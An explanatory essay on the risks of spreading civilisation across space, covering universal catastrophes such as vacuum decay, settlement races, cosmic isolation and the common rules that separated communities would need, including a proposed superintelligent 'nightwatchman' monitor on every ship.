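Physicists use the term light cone for the region of space and time that signals or ships leaving a place now could ever reach. In a universe that didn't expand, any two light cones would eventually overlap, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Two groups could gain time by moving further apart, but they could never get out of each other's reach. The real universe is expanding, which will eventually cut distant places off from one another. Until then, a disaster spreading at the speed of light would take about four years to reach Earth from the nearest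 star beyond the Sun, up to about 75,000 years from the far side of the Milky Way, and 2.5 million years from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy.

Most harms also weaken with distance. The blast from an exploding star spreads over an ever larger sphere, so it does little to a planet a thousand light years away. The exceptions would be disasters that renew themselves as they spread, as a forest fire does.

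### Disasters with no limit to their range

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that disasters reaching every territory in space are probably possible, and that people who settled many star systems would sooner or later set one off. (He told a commenter that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.) He sorts dangers by how far they reach. A volcano, nuclear war or asteroid can ruin one planet, and a supernova can ruin several star systems but not a galaxy. Separation protects very well against these local disasters, because people on enough other worlds would survive them.

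Vacuum decay would have no such limit. The known properties of atoms depend on the state of empty space, and physicists can't rule out that a more stable state exists. If one does, space is like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something knocked one spot out of the hollow, that spot would drop to the more stable state and pull the surrounding space with it. A bubble with different physics inside would grow at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it met. Nobody could see it coming, because light from the bubble would arrive at the same time as the bubble itself.

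This is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, even over the lifetime of the universe. Stone worries that somebody could cause it, accidentally or deliberately, by concentrating enough energy in a tiny space. Nobody knows whether that would take the energy of one star, a hundred stars or a galaxy.

A self-replicating spacecraft would land, build copies of itself from local material and send them on. If the number of machines doubled with each round of copying, 37 rounds would produce more than one for each of a hundred billion stars. Stone worries about machines that carry powerful lasers and attack every civilisation they find.

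He lists ten dangers. For each, he guesses the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened.

| Danger | Possible? | Would it end a galactic civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
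| Time travel | 10% | 50% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |

If the ten were independent, these guesses would imply a 99.6% chance that at least one danger is both possible and fatal, which is far more confidence than guesses can support. Stone says that a conservative figure for the speculative physics would be nearer 1% than 10%. By February 2026, in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (Stone, 2026), his estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation varied from day to day between 20% and 70%. He had also changed his mind about war in space and now expected it to favour defenders, which would make hostile machines less of a threat.

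Some dangers in the table have little to do with separation. Aliens and other universes would be just as dangerous if humans never left Earth. Lukas Finnveden, replying under Stone's first essay, pointed out that societal collapse differs from the other dangers because it doesn't automatically spread from one society to all the others.

Finnveden also questioned the 50% estimate for vacuum decay. It came from a survey about whether the decay is possible in principle, and the survey's figure for whether anyone could trigger it was much lower. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden replied that physics also permits a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kg, which nobody could build because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kg. He seems to be right, so 50% is probably too high for the risk that settlers would create. But even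 a much lower figure would matter, because so many settlements might share the danger.

### More settlements, more sources of danger

Suppose each star system has a chance *p* per century of setting off a disaster that destroys everyone. With *N* systems over *T* centuries, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺᵀ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one system gets through one century without causing the disaster. Everyone survives only if every system does this in every century, so the formula raises 1 − *p* to the power *N* × *T*.

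If *p* is one in a million, the risk grows like this:

| Star systems | Risk over one century | Risk over ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

A group with one system among 100,000 controls only a hundred-thousandth of this risk, so its spillover share *s* in the earlier formula for what leaks across a boundary is 0.99999. Banning every dangerous experiment at home would barely reduce the group's chance of dying.

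Ord's reply to Stone's essay models both this risk and the benefit of spreading out. In the model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody's. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so local disasters end civilisation everywhere only if they strike every planet in the same century.

| Planets | Local disasters strike them all | One planet destroys everybody | Total risk per century |
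|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 100 | Practically none | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | Practically none | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically none | 63% | 63% |

The first few planets greatly reduce the risk that civilisation ends. The safest number is about six, and each planet after that adds more danger than it removes. With 100,000 planets, civilisation is about as likely to end in a given century as it was with one. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, so they aren't a reason to aim for six planets. But the risk falls and then rises for a wide range of figures, as long as the chance of a universal disaster isn't zero.

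Together, 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total at 1% per century, each system would have to keep its own risk to about one in ten trillion. Ord thinks a single civilisation might get its risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries, but he is less sure that anyone could reach one in ten trillion. Good relations between settlements wouldn't be enough, because friendly settlements can also have accidents.

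Ord doubts that adding people increases the danger as much as adding settlements does. A well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizen, so doubling its population needn't double the danger. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might, because any one of them could decide not to prioritize safety. If he is right, the danger comes from the independence that separation is meant to provide, and a trillion people under one careful government could be safer than a million people under a thousand governments.

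### Reasons the risk may be smaller

The true value of *p* may be zero. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, compares the situation to tossing a coin without knowing whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. Each head makes the two-headed coin more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that physics forbids universal disasters, and a 50% chance that *p* is one in a million. A million systems then face a 32% risk in their first century instead of 63%, and the total can never exceed 50% however long they wait. If they survive that century, the chance that they live in the safe kind of universe rises from 50% to 73%. (Philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from surviving, since nobody could have observed the alternative.)

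Stone accepts the comparison but answers that a galactic civilisation needs the two-headed coin, and would struggle to tell it from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide in advance. If a million systems survive for a century, they have good evidence against a *p* of one in a million, but almost none against a *p* of one in a trillion, which could still destroy them later.

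The risk could also fall over time. If the total risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the risk over all of time is just under 2%. But rapid expansion makes this much harder. If the number of settlements doubles every century, each settlement has to cut its own risk by three quarters every century for the total to halve.

The formula also treats settlements as independent, but they may not be. If wise people everywhere come to similar moral conclusions, they will probably all refuse to run experiments that could destroy everyone. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to worry less. Settlers would need to agree only about this, not about religion or art. Settlements would also tend to make the same choices if the same AI systems ran them all. A million copies of a careful system might be hardly more dangerous than one, but any undiscovered flaw would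 be in every copy.

Groups that separate are the least likely to benefit from agreement about values, because they leave over deep disagreements and want to govern themselves differently. Their descendants might disagree even more. Such agreement also does little to prevent accidents, unless it leads every settlement to take the same precautions.

A more optimistic argument is that a very large and capable civilisation would discover any such danger before a small group could, and could then negotiate a treaty or safely enforce a ban. This is plausible while one civilisation does most of the research and controls most of the resources, but less so after a division into thousands of equal territories, where no one has an overwhelming lead. A warning would also take up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and someone on the far side might discover the danger by causing the accident before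 the warning arrived. Other commenters expect settlers to solve the problem by taking AI monitors with them, but that would be a common rule, which separation alone wouldn't provide.

### Outrunning a disaster

Flying apart at nearly the speed of light may not protect people from every disaster, because a signal from one probe can still catch another. Jelle Donders suggested in the same discussion that probes flying in opposite directions at that speed would separate at nearly twice the speed of light, so no disaster could catch them all. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds don't add up like this. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it, as measured from either probe.

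The expansion of the universe changes this over very long distances. A light signal sent from Earth today can reach only places that are now within 16.5 billion light years, because the space between Earth and anything farther away grows too fast. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those that astronomers can observe. Each year, its radius shrinks by about one light year, measured on a map that expands with the universe, and about three galaxies pass out of reach.

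By Ord's rule, a ship that maintains 99% of the speed of light can get 99% as far as light can. It could therefore stay ahead of a disaster that started on Earth if it had a head start of about 165 million years, the time the affectable universe will take to lose 1% of its radius. At 90% of the speed of light, the ship would need a head start of nearly two billion years.

But if the travellers stop and settle on a planet after 165 million years, a disaster that starts on Earth then will still reach them. To settle beyond the reach of events at home, they have to travel more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe, and the halfway point is about 8.25 billion light years away on that map. Even at nearly the speed of light, this takes around 12 billion years, almost as long as the universe has existed. Keeping up this speed is also difficult, because a coasting ship slows down relative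 to the galaxies it passes as space expands. A slower expedition might never get far enough.

Outrunning a disaster could save some people but not the territories they left behind. After Keys's correction, Donders imagined the survivors as a thin shell of settlements moving outward around a growing region of destruction. These settlements could also start new disasters.

### When the expansion of space creates real isolation

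A group that wants isolation will eventually get it even if it stays put. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, while space expands between the Local Group and its neighbours. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, nothing leaving the Local Group will be able to reach another group of galaxies. Earlier estimates were 100 and 175 billion years. Other groups will become isolated at roughly the same time.

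He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. In the era of isolation, a nearly perfect boundary that nobody has to guard separates the groups of galaxies. A disaster in one group can't spread to the others, and the inhabitants of each can live as they like without endangering the rest.

Settlements will lose contact with one another far too late to solve the problem. If the danger stays constant, an even chance of lasting 150 billion years requires all the settlements within reach of one another to run a combined risk of no more than about one in two billion per century. Some distant settlements will lose contact much sooner, but neighbouring groups of galaxies will share their risks for nearly the whole period.

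Neighbours inside one group of galaxies will never become isolated from each other. By the time the Local Group is alone, the Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged, and the small galaxies around them will have joined them within about 450 billion years. If a treaty had given the Milky Way to one community and Andromeda to another, their descendants would live in the same galaxy. A division meant to isolate communities from each other would have to give each one whole groups of galaxies that gravity holds together.

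All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team reported hints that it may be changing. The team had tracked dark energy's influence over the past 11 billion years using the largest 3D map of the universe ever made, according to Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker* (2025) explains that constant dark energy would eventually separate all particles by unbridgeable distances, while changing dark energy allows other futures.

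The evidence was strong but fell short of the 5 sigma that physicists normally require for a discovery. Sigma measures how unlikely a result is to be a fluke, and the evidence reached at most 4.2, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mysterious Dark Energy Might Be Weakening*. The astrophysicist George Efstathiou, who wasn't involved, said the measurements weren't yet decisive.

A small change would make little difference, since Ord finds roughly the same limits as long as the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration eventually stopped for good, distant groups might never lose contact, and they would continue to face shared dangers.

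### Racing for unclaimed stars

A group can also lose what it wanted from space without any disaster. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models settlers spreading outward when nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems and whoever reaches a system first keeps it. He assumes that settlers want different things, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that the process lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

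Suppose stars are ten light years apart and everyone's ships fly at 10% of the speed of light, so each journey takes 100 years. Careful settlers stay at each star for 400 years and build a pleasant society before sending out new ships. Hasty settlers strip the star of whatever they can use quickly and leave after 100 years. The careful group advances ten light years every 500 years, and the hasty group advances the same distance every 200 years. After 10,000 years, the careful group could have travelled 200 light years, but the hasty group would have travelled 500 and reached every star on the way first.

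The same thing happens among the hasty settlers. In Hanson's model, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

- *R* is the resources that a colony has when it launches its ships.
- *C* is the cost of each ship.
- *A* is the number of ships that it must launch for one to survive the trip.

If a colony has 2,000 units of resources, each ship takes one unit to build and one ship in 1,000 survives, the colony founds two new colonies on average, so *G* is 2. Its settlers could leave earlier, with only half the resources, and still found one. Those who do so pull ahead of those who wait, so settlers leave earlier and earlier until *G* falls to 1 at the frontier. Each colony there launches many ships, of which only one survives on average, and all the growth at each star is lost on the way to the next.

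Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and mostly leaves the slow-burning trunks. A patient group of settlers might therefore follow more slowly and use the resources that grow too slowly to interest people in a hurry. They would have few competitors, because anyone else who had fallen behind the frontier would be trying to catch up. But they would have to want what was left, which might not include a living planet with useful minerals.

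Governments might try to prevent the race by giving each group title to certain stars and punishing anyone who took them early. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list reply to Wei Dai, Hanson explained why this would be hard. Property rights that have any effect would slow the frontier, so people who ignore them could get ahead, as the Sooners did in Oklahoma. The resources needed to catch them then grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai thought the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, so they would have to leave as early as the people they might need to stop.

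The race may not turn out this badly. Hanson's settlers make short trips over many generations, so selection has plenty of time to favour the hasty. *Space races* describes ships that travel very long distances over few generations, so evolutionary pressure would have less influence. That model uses limited resources but isn't designed for speed, and competition within a civilisation could still change its strategy. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they agree on rules before the first ships leave, they don't have to race each other.

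### Why agreement doesn't stop settlers who want only to expand

Most groups in such a race would have some use for the stars besides fuel. Suppose two such groups, A and B, compete for 100 galaxies. Racing burns some of them, and the table shows how many each side has left to use.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 70 |
| **A races** | A 70, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

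A ends up with more by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race, and each gets 30 galaxies instead of the 50 it would get if both went slowly. This is the same free-rider problem as with clean air. If A and B can make promises that each trusts the other to keep, they will both agree to go slowly, because each gains 20 galaxies.

Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with a race against what he calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If B is a swarm of locusts, it doesn't count the galaxies it burns as a loss. A treaty to go slowly would save A a great deal but deprive B of what it wants.

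A could offer the locusts extra galaxies to burn if they left the rest alone. Locusts that could be patient might accept, especially if A was well armed. But the deal would last only as long as they stayed patient, and it would give them more resources to use in demanding another. Locusts that refused such deals would also expand faster than those that accepted, so over time they would make up a growing share of all locusts.

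Copying the locusts doesn't help either. Carlsmith treats them as a case where the strategy-stealing assumption may fail. Suppose the locusts can travel 1% faster by burning every galaxy they reach. On a journey of a million light years, they would arrive almost 20,000 years before a group travelling at half the speed of light. A group that wants a home could keep up only by burning its galaxies too, which would destroy the home it wanted.

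It is uncertain how much speed the burning would add. A ship that already flies at 99.9% of the speed of light needs more than three times as much energy to reach 99.99%, and over a million light years this saves only about 900 years. A careful group that left a thousand years earlier would still arrive first. The locusts' advantage nearly disappears if ships can get close to the speed of light using a small part of a galaxy's resources, but it could be large if travel is slow and fuel is scarce.

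Locusts may also never exist, since hardly anyone today wants expansion for its own sake. But in Hanson's race, they could develop without anyone planning it. Settlers who enjoy moving on will, on average, leave sooner than settlers who have to be persuaded, so their descendants will fill the frontier. Carlsmith isn't certain that the result would be worthless, because locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build starships and might also be conscious and have varied lives. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to just let it happen.

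An agreement among everyone else could still help by preventing anyone from creating locusts, or by stopping them while they were few. That would mean using force against a group that had never consented, before it had traveled too far to catch.

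## The common rules that separation still needs

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *A Framework for Utopia* (1974) that no single society could suit everybody because people differ too much. He proposed that any group should be free to found a community on its own principles, and that everyone should be free to join any community that will admit them and to leave if they dislike it. A community could be as strict as it liked. For example, a commune could make every member share their income, although Nozick thought a national government had no right to do that.

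The writer Scott Alexander illustrated a similar idea with a fictional archipelago in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island, radical capitalists another, and people struggling to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave doughnuts out at work.

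Both designs have a central authority, which Alexander calls UniGov.

### What two utopias leave to the centre

| Task | Nozick's framework | Alexander's Archipelago |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The authority stops communities from invading or robbing one another | Every community pays towards one army, which stops any invader |
| Spillovers | The authority settles disputes that communities can't settle peacefully | UniGov can order a community to cut carbon emissions that threaten others, and send the army if it refuses |
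| Unwanted media | Nozick doesn't say | Nobody may broadcast to a community that doesn't want it |
| Leaving | The authority enforces each person's right to leave | Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free journey out |
| Children | Somebody must make sure they know what other lives are possible, but Nozick doesn't say how | UniGov sets rules for raising children and teaches every child about the other communities |
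| People whom no community wants | Nozick doesn't say | The capital admits anyone |

Nozick says little about how to keep the central authority under control. He calls the problem difficult and important, and leaves it to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. Alexander imagines that the islanders are proud of UniGov and mostly happy to pay its taxes, but his scenario relies on a wizard, and that support would be harder to get in a real society.

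UniGov also has to decide what counts as a spillover. Carbon dioxide is an easy case because anyone can measure it. But Alexander begins his essay with harms that are harder to judge, such as a cigarette advertisement that injures nobody directly but makes smoking seem normal. A law against only violence and theft misses such harms, but if the law also covers indirect harms, every group can describe its neighbours' way of life as one. Each group can live by its own answer on its own island, but the same dispute could arise between islands. The Christians might complain that the island next door tempts their teenagers simply by existing, and UniGov would have to rule on whether that counts. Founders can avoid some of these disputes by listing in advance the spillovers that the centre may act on.

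The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks libertarians have to choose between two kinds of union. One leaves communities alone, and might therefore contain no community that respects its members' freedom. The other protects freedom everywhere, and might become a strong authority with little respect for people whose traditions differ from its own. In *Two constructions of libertarianism* (2009), he finds no third way and cautiously prefers to leave communities alone. He also rejects Nozick's claim that the framework amounts to a minimal state, one that does little more than protect people from force and theft, according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*

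A defender of strict communities can reply that nobody has to live in one. In Nozick's abstract model, people create and enter new worlds at no cost, so anyone who stays must think there is nowhere better. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that real people may stay because moving costs too much or because somebody is stopping them. Alexander has similar doubts, noting that Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons.

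A community can also change after people have joined it. Nozick recognises that it is harsher to tell people to leave than to tell them not to join, especially once they have settled there. He suggests that people joining a community sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if the community departs from an agreed structure, which they could use to move. Such a contract would be valuable to a family that joins an enclave for its schools without AI. But it would protect them only if a court independent of the community would enforce it.

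### Leaving takes two governments

People can leave only if the place they live in lets them go and some other place lets them in. No community can secure both for its own members, so the right to leave is itself a shared good.

Leaving a country requires both freedom to go and another country willing to take you in, and Germany's history has examples of each being denied. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, so anyone who got out had somewhere to go. More than 2.5 million people left before East Germany's government closed the border in Berlin in August 1961. Its guards then shot people who tried to cross. Jews in Germany had the opposite problem in 1938. Their government was driving them out, but when 32 countries met at Évian in France that July to discuss the refugees, nearly all of them declined to take many more.

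Each community would rather somebody else took in the people who leave. Suppose ten communities together produce 100 leavers a year whom few communities want, and housing and training each one costs 20,000. If the communities share the bill, each pays 200,000 a year. If only one accepts the leavers, it pays 2 million a year and will soon want to refuse them too. Alexander's open capital would solve this as long as UniGov's taxes paid for it.

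Enforcing the right to leave is harder, because someone has to do it inside territories that would rather keep their people. Alexander has UniGov burn any city that uses coercion to keep someone in, but that would also ruin everyone else who lived there. His embassies are a better idea because they would give people somewhere safe to ask for help, though every community would have to accept officials it didn't control.

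Those officials would have to decide difficult cases, such as Nozick's examples of a person who promised to work for the community in return for an education, one who is abandoning a family, and one who has committed a crime. Nozick also asks what leavers may take with them. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with that question in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), after a colony of Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, expelled some of its members. They sued for a share of the colony's assets, and the court refused. When a community owns everything its members have worked for, the prospect of leaving with nothing can keep them there even if no one stops them from going.

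Exit charges can be fair. Alexander worries about parents who move to a high-tax island for its excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. He suggests that UniGov charge them extra tax, and perhaps keep the money itself, so that a lesbian who fled the Christian island doesn't have to subsidise that island. But a government can also use a charge to trap people. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants for their higher education. Many of them were Jews hoping to go to Israel, and for some the bill was many times their yearly salary. The government soon stopped collecting it under pressure from the United States. The common rules therefore need a maximum charge, and someone outside the territory who can insist on it.

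Even where the law lets everyone leave their group, some people will find leaving much harder than others do. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, notes that exit depends on the group, the society outside it and the leaver's own position. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women often have the least realistic chance of leaving the groups that restrict them most, for instance because they had less schooling or married young.

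Requiring parents to educate their children could ensure that the children know about life outside their community. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* opposes this, partly because the government could then dictate the correct view on controversial subjects. It expects most communities to teach useful skills anyway, since they have to earn a living by trading with outsiders, and trade also brings news of the world. Children who received too little education could sue their parents or the community's leaders once they grew up. This might deter some neglect, but people who have never heard of the courts are unlikely to use them, and damages would come too late to give them an education as children.

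Alexander's compulsory class would reach children in time, but it conflicts with his rule that each community decides how much outside information to let in. Parents who moved to an island to protect their children from certain ideas would have to admit a teacher whose job was to describe those ideas.

### Limiting power, independence or numbers

UniGov's army can reach any island, but no army could police a galaxy in the same way. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody conquers an occupied galaxy, the neighbours may not find out for millions of years. Each neighbour would also rather leave the punishment to someone else. And punishment is useless against a disaster like vacuum decay, which would leave nobody to carry it out. Rules for space therefore have to prevent the worst offences.

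Making these rules would be slow once people had spread out. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light years across that includes the Milky Way. Delegates from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, even if they travelled as digital copies sent by radio, and their decisions would take as long to get back. If groups of galaxies lose contact after about 150 billion years, as Ord estimates, the congress could complete fewer than 1,400 rounds of travel and reply. A congress for the Milky Way alone could complete a round in about 100,000 years. Tomasik concludes that the easiest time to agree is before the first ships leave.

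Stone expects settlers to cause a universal disaster sooner or later, and has looked for rules that could prevent one. These rules would limit the power, independence or number of settlements.

Settlements could limit power by capping the resources each may own below the smallest amount that could start a disaster. Suppose it takes the output of 100 stars to trigger vacuum decay, and the cap is ten stars. No settlement could trigger it alone, but ten could do so together, so the rules would also have to cover alliances and mergers. A cap would fail if one star were enough, since every settlement has a star. It would also do nothing about dangers that need little energy, such as self-replicating machines.

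Stone considers an enforcer that would monitor communications, draw borders and destroy any settlement that grew too large. Only the enforcer could lawfully own enough to do this. It might become corrupt, its values might drift, or it might cause the disaster itself. In the example, an enforcer able to defeat ten settlements of ten stars each would need at least 100 stars, the amount that nobody can safely own. If defenders had a tenfold advantage, it would need 1,000. A defence advantage therefore protects a small territory from its neighbours but also makes the common rules harder to enforce against it.

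Settlements could do without an enforcer if they all agreed to act together against any settlement that exceeded the cap. They would have a selfish reason to, because an oversized neighbour might attack them. But a few settlements that thought the cap was foolish could pool their resources, and Stone expects this to happen a lot if there are billions of settlements. He also quotes a suggestion by Jacob Watts to build monitors into every settlement's machinery. They would delete all irrelevant data, have little power and raise an alarm if anyone started building something dangerous. Such monitors are less frightening than a single enforcer, but somebody would still have to respond to the alarm, and the nearest help might be years away.

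The founders could limit independence by sending the same AI systems to run every star system, with updates from a central place as people discovered new dangers. A mistake at the centre would reach every settlement, and separatists would lose the independence they left to gain. A milder version would require settlements to agree only about experiments that could destroy everyone.

People could instead limit the number of settlements. They could stay in the Solar System, though Stone rejects this because it would waste almost everything the universe has to offer. They could send out only machines, to collect energy or do other useful work, so that no independent group could start a disaster there. Or they could live in virtual worlds, on computers that gave them no way to affect anything outside. Each group could then have a whole world to itself while using far fewer resources. But the residents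 would depend completely on whoever ran the computers, and some thinkers, such as David Pearce, argue that digital minds can't be conscious, in which case nobody would be living in those worlds.

If aliens exist, they would weaken any plan to limit the number of settlements, because people can't control how many settlements aliens start. Stone doesn't favour any one of his remedies.

### A guard in every star system

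Forethought proposes putting the enforcer on the ships. It would be a superintelligent AI called a nightwatchman, after another name for Nozick's minimal state.

1. Every ship leaving the Solar System carries a nightwatchman, which remains stronger than anyone else in the new settlement.
2. The nightwatchman watches for attempts to seize other people's resources, destroy the universe or create suffering on an enormous scale. This probably means monitoring every large factory and powerful AI system.
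3. No ship may leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman.
4. The rules change only when a legitimate authority, such as a vote of all the settlements, sends an update.

The settlers would otherwise govern themselves, though the nightwatchman could also help them trade. Suppose Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, wants blissful minds to exist. Earl, on Earth, pays for computers that run them, and in return Andy promises to run copies of Earl. From far away, the two kinds of computer might look the same, and even if Earl could detect a fraud, he would learn of it only after paying for two million years. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check whether Andy was keeping his promise.

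If every nightwatchman has the same design, one flaw could affect them all. Using different designs avoids this but creates more chances for at least one to fail. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and a single failure could let vacuum decay destroy everyone. But if the flaw makes a nightwatchman oppress the people it is guarding, 100 designs would be much better, because each flaw would affect only about a hundredth of the settlements.

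Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has isolated groups of galaxies from one another, though nothing would then stop a cruel government from making its own people suffer.

Tomasik suggests having every faction live in every galaxy, as a check that needs no superior power. The government of a distant galaxy could kill a visiting inspector and deny it, but would find it much harder to remove a large part of its own population. This would help people keep their agreements, but they would lose much of the separation they wanted.

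### Too little control and too much

Joe Carlsmith sees a dilemma in plans like these. Without enough common control, whoever is most willing to sacrifice everything else for power may end up controlling the future, as in the race against locusts. But preventing such groups from forming or growing might mean restricting settlement, reproduction, technology and weapons. Carlsmith compares such control to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

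Nozick expected a similar problem with people who want to force everyone into one kind of community. They would oppose his framework as long as anyone disagreed with them.

Too much control could leave everyone under a tyranny with nowhere to escape to. Even a well-meaning authority might shut out newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do, and people might stop experimenting and learning. Carlsmith warns that those who call for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. Control might also fail, because the authority would have to survive internal conflicts, unexpected events and gradual changes in its own values. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least to stop locusts.

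A short list of common rules only partly reduces the danger, because an authority strong enough to stop any settlement from building a doomsday weapon could also stop it from doing anything else, even if the rules forbade it. Founders would have to limit the authority's power in some other way, for example by giving the monitoring to one body and the weapons to another so that neither could act alone. This division would slow the response to a real emergency.

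### Goods that people value wherever they are

Some goods lie outside any boundary a group could draw, such as the survival of wild tigers or an end to factory farming in other countries. Many people want such goods for moral reasons, and Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calls them moral public goods.

Tomasik gives an example in which two groups compete to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of the animals in them. Each group has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so competing has an expected value of 50 for each. Splitting the land might be no better, since each group would still object to what happened in the other half. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. If the welfarists removed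 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, each group might get an outcome it values at about 60.

The gains can be much larger when everyone shares a goal, even one they care about only slightly. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy:

1. Each owner can fill their galaxy with something only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, or with "consensium", which stands for anything that everybody values, such as happy, flourishing civilisations.
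2. An owner values a galaxy full of their own copies at 1, and a galaxy full of consensium, wherever it is, at 0.001.
3. If they all decide separately, they all choose copies, and each gets 1.
4. If they all choose consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, and each gets 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

If the owners divide up the galaxies and never cooperate again, each gets only a thousandth of what they could have had.

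But the owners face a free-rider problem. An owner who filled their own galaxy with copies while everyone else chose consensium would get 1 + 999.999, or 1,000.999.

The gains also depend on having many owners. If 100 rulers held 10,000 galaxies each, each ruler would value their own copies at 10,000 and a million galaxies of consensium at only 1,000, so none of them would want the deal.

A second example shows both effects. A world has $100 trillion to spend, and its people value copies of themselves five billion times as much as consensium but also need some basic goods.

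| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When they decide together, each dollar that a person gives up brings $10 billion of consensium, because everyone else gives up a dollar too.

Forethought hoped that voluntary contracts could fund shared goods, but found they probably couldn't. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it needs only 90%, everyone hopes to be among the 10% who don't pay. People with advanced technology might even change their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and leave those who still did to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours one government, or a fairly small number,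 with the power to tax. It warns against a world of millions of independent states that nobody can force to contribute.

Another possibility, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, needs no enforcement. If the universe contains huge numbers of people who reason alike, a person who decides to contribute has evidence that the others are contributing too. Free riding becomes less appealing, because a free rider should expect the others to free ride as well. But this argument persuades only people who count evidence about distant strangers' choices as a reason to act, and many philosophers don't.

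The case for a common fund is weaker if people in the future give as they do now. Most seem to spend a fairly fixed share of their money on good causes, so they wouldn't give more if each dollar did more good. A fund could also buy the wrong things. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving large parts of space as nature preserves, which it counts as having no value. People who want a preserve would disagree, so contributors should settle what the fund may buy before they pay into it.

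### A checklist for proposals

Anyone proposing a separation should be able to complete a table like this one. If nobody could enforce a rule, the group should plan as though the rule didn't exist.

| Issue | Agree before the split | Monitor afterwards | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Borders, and who must help whom | Weapons and military build-up | A joint army or a strong guarantor |
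| Spillovers | Which harms count, and a limit for each | Air, water, heat and debris | A court that can impose penalties on every territory |
| Leaving | What people may take with them, and the most they can owe | Threats, refusals and exit charges | Outside officials with an office in each territory |
| Admission | A place that must accept anyone, and who pays for it | How many people are still waiting for a home | The common government, using taxes |
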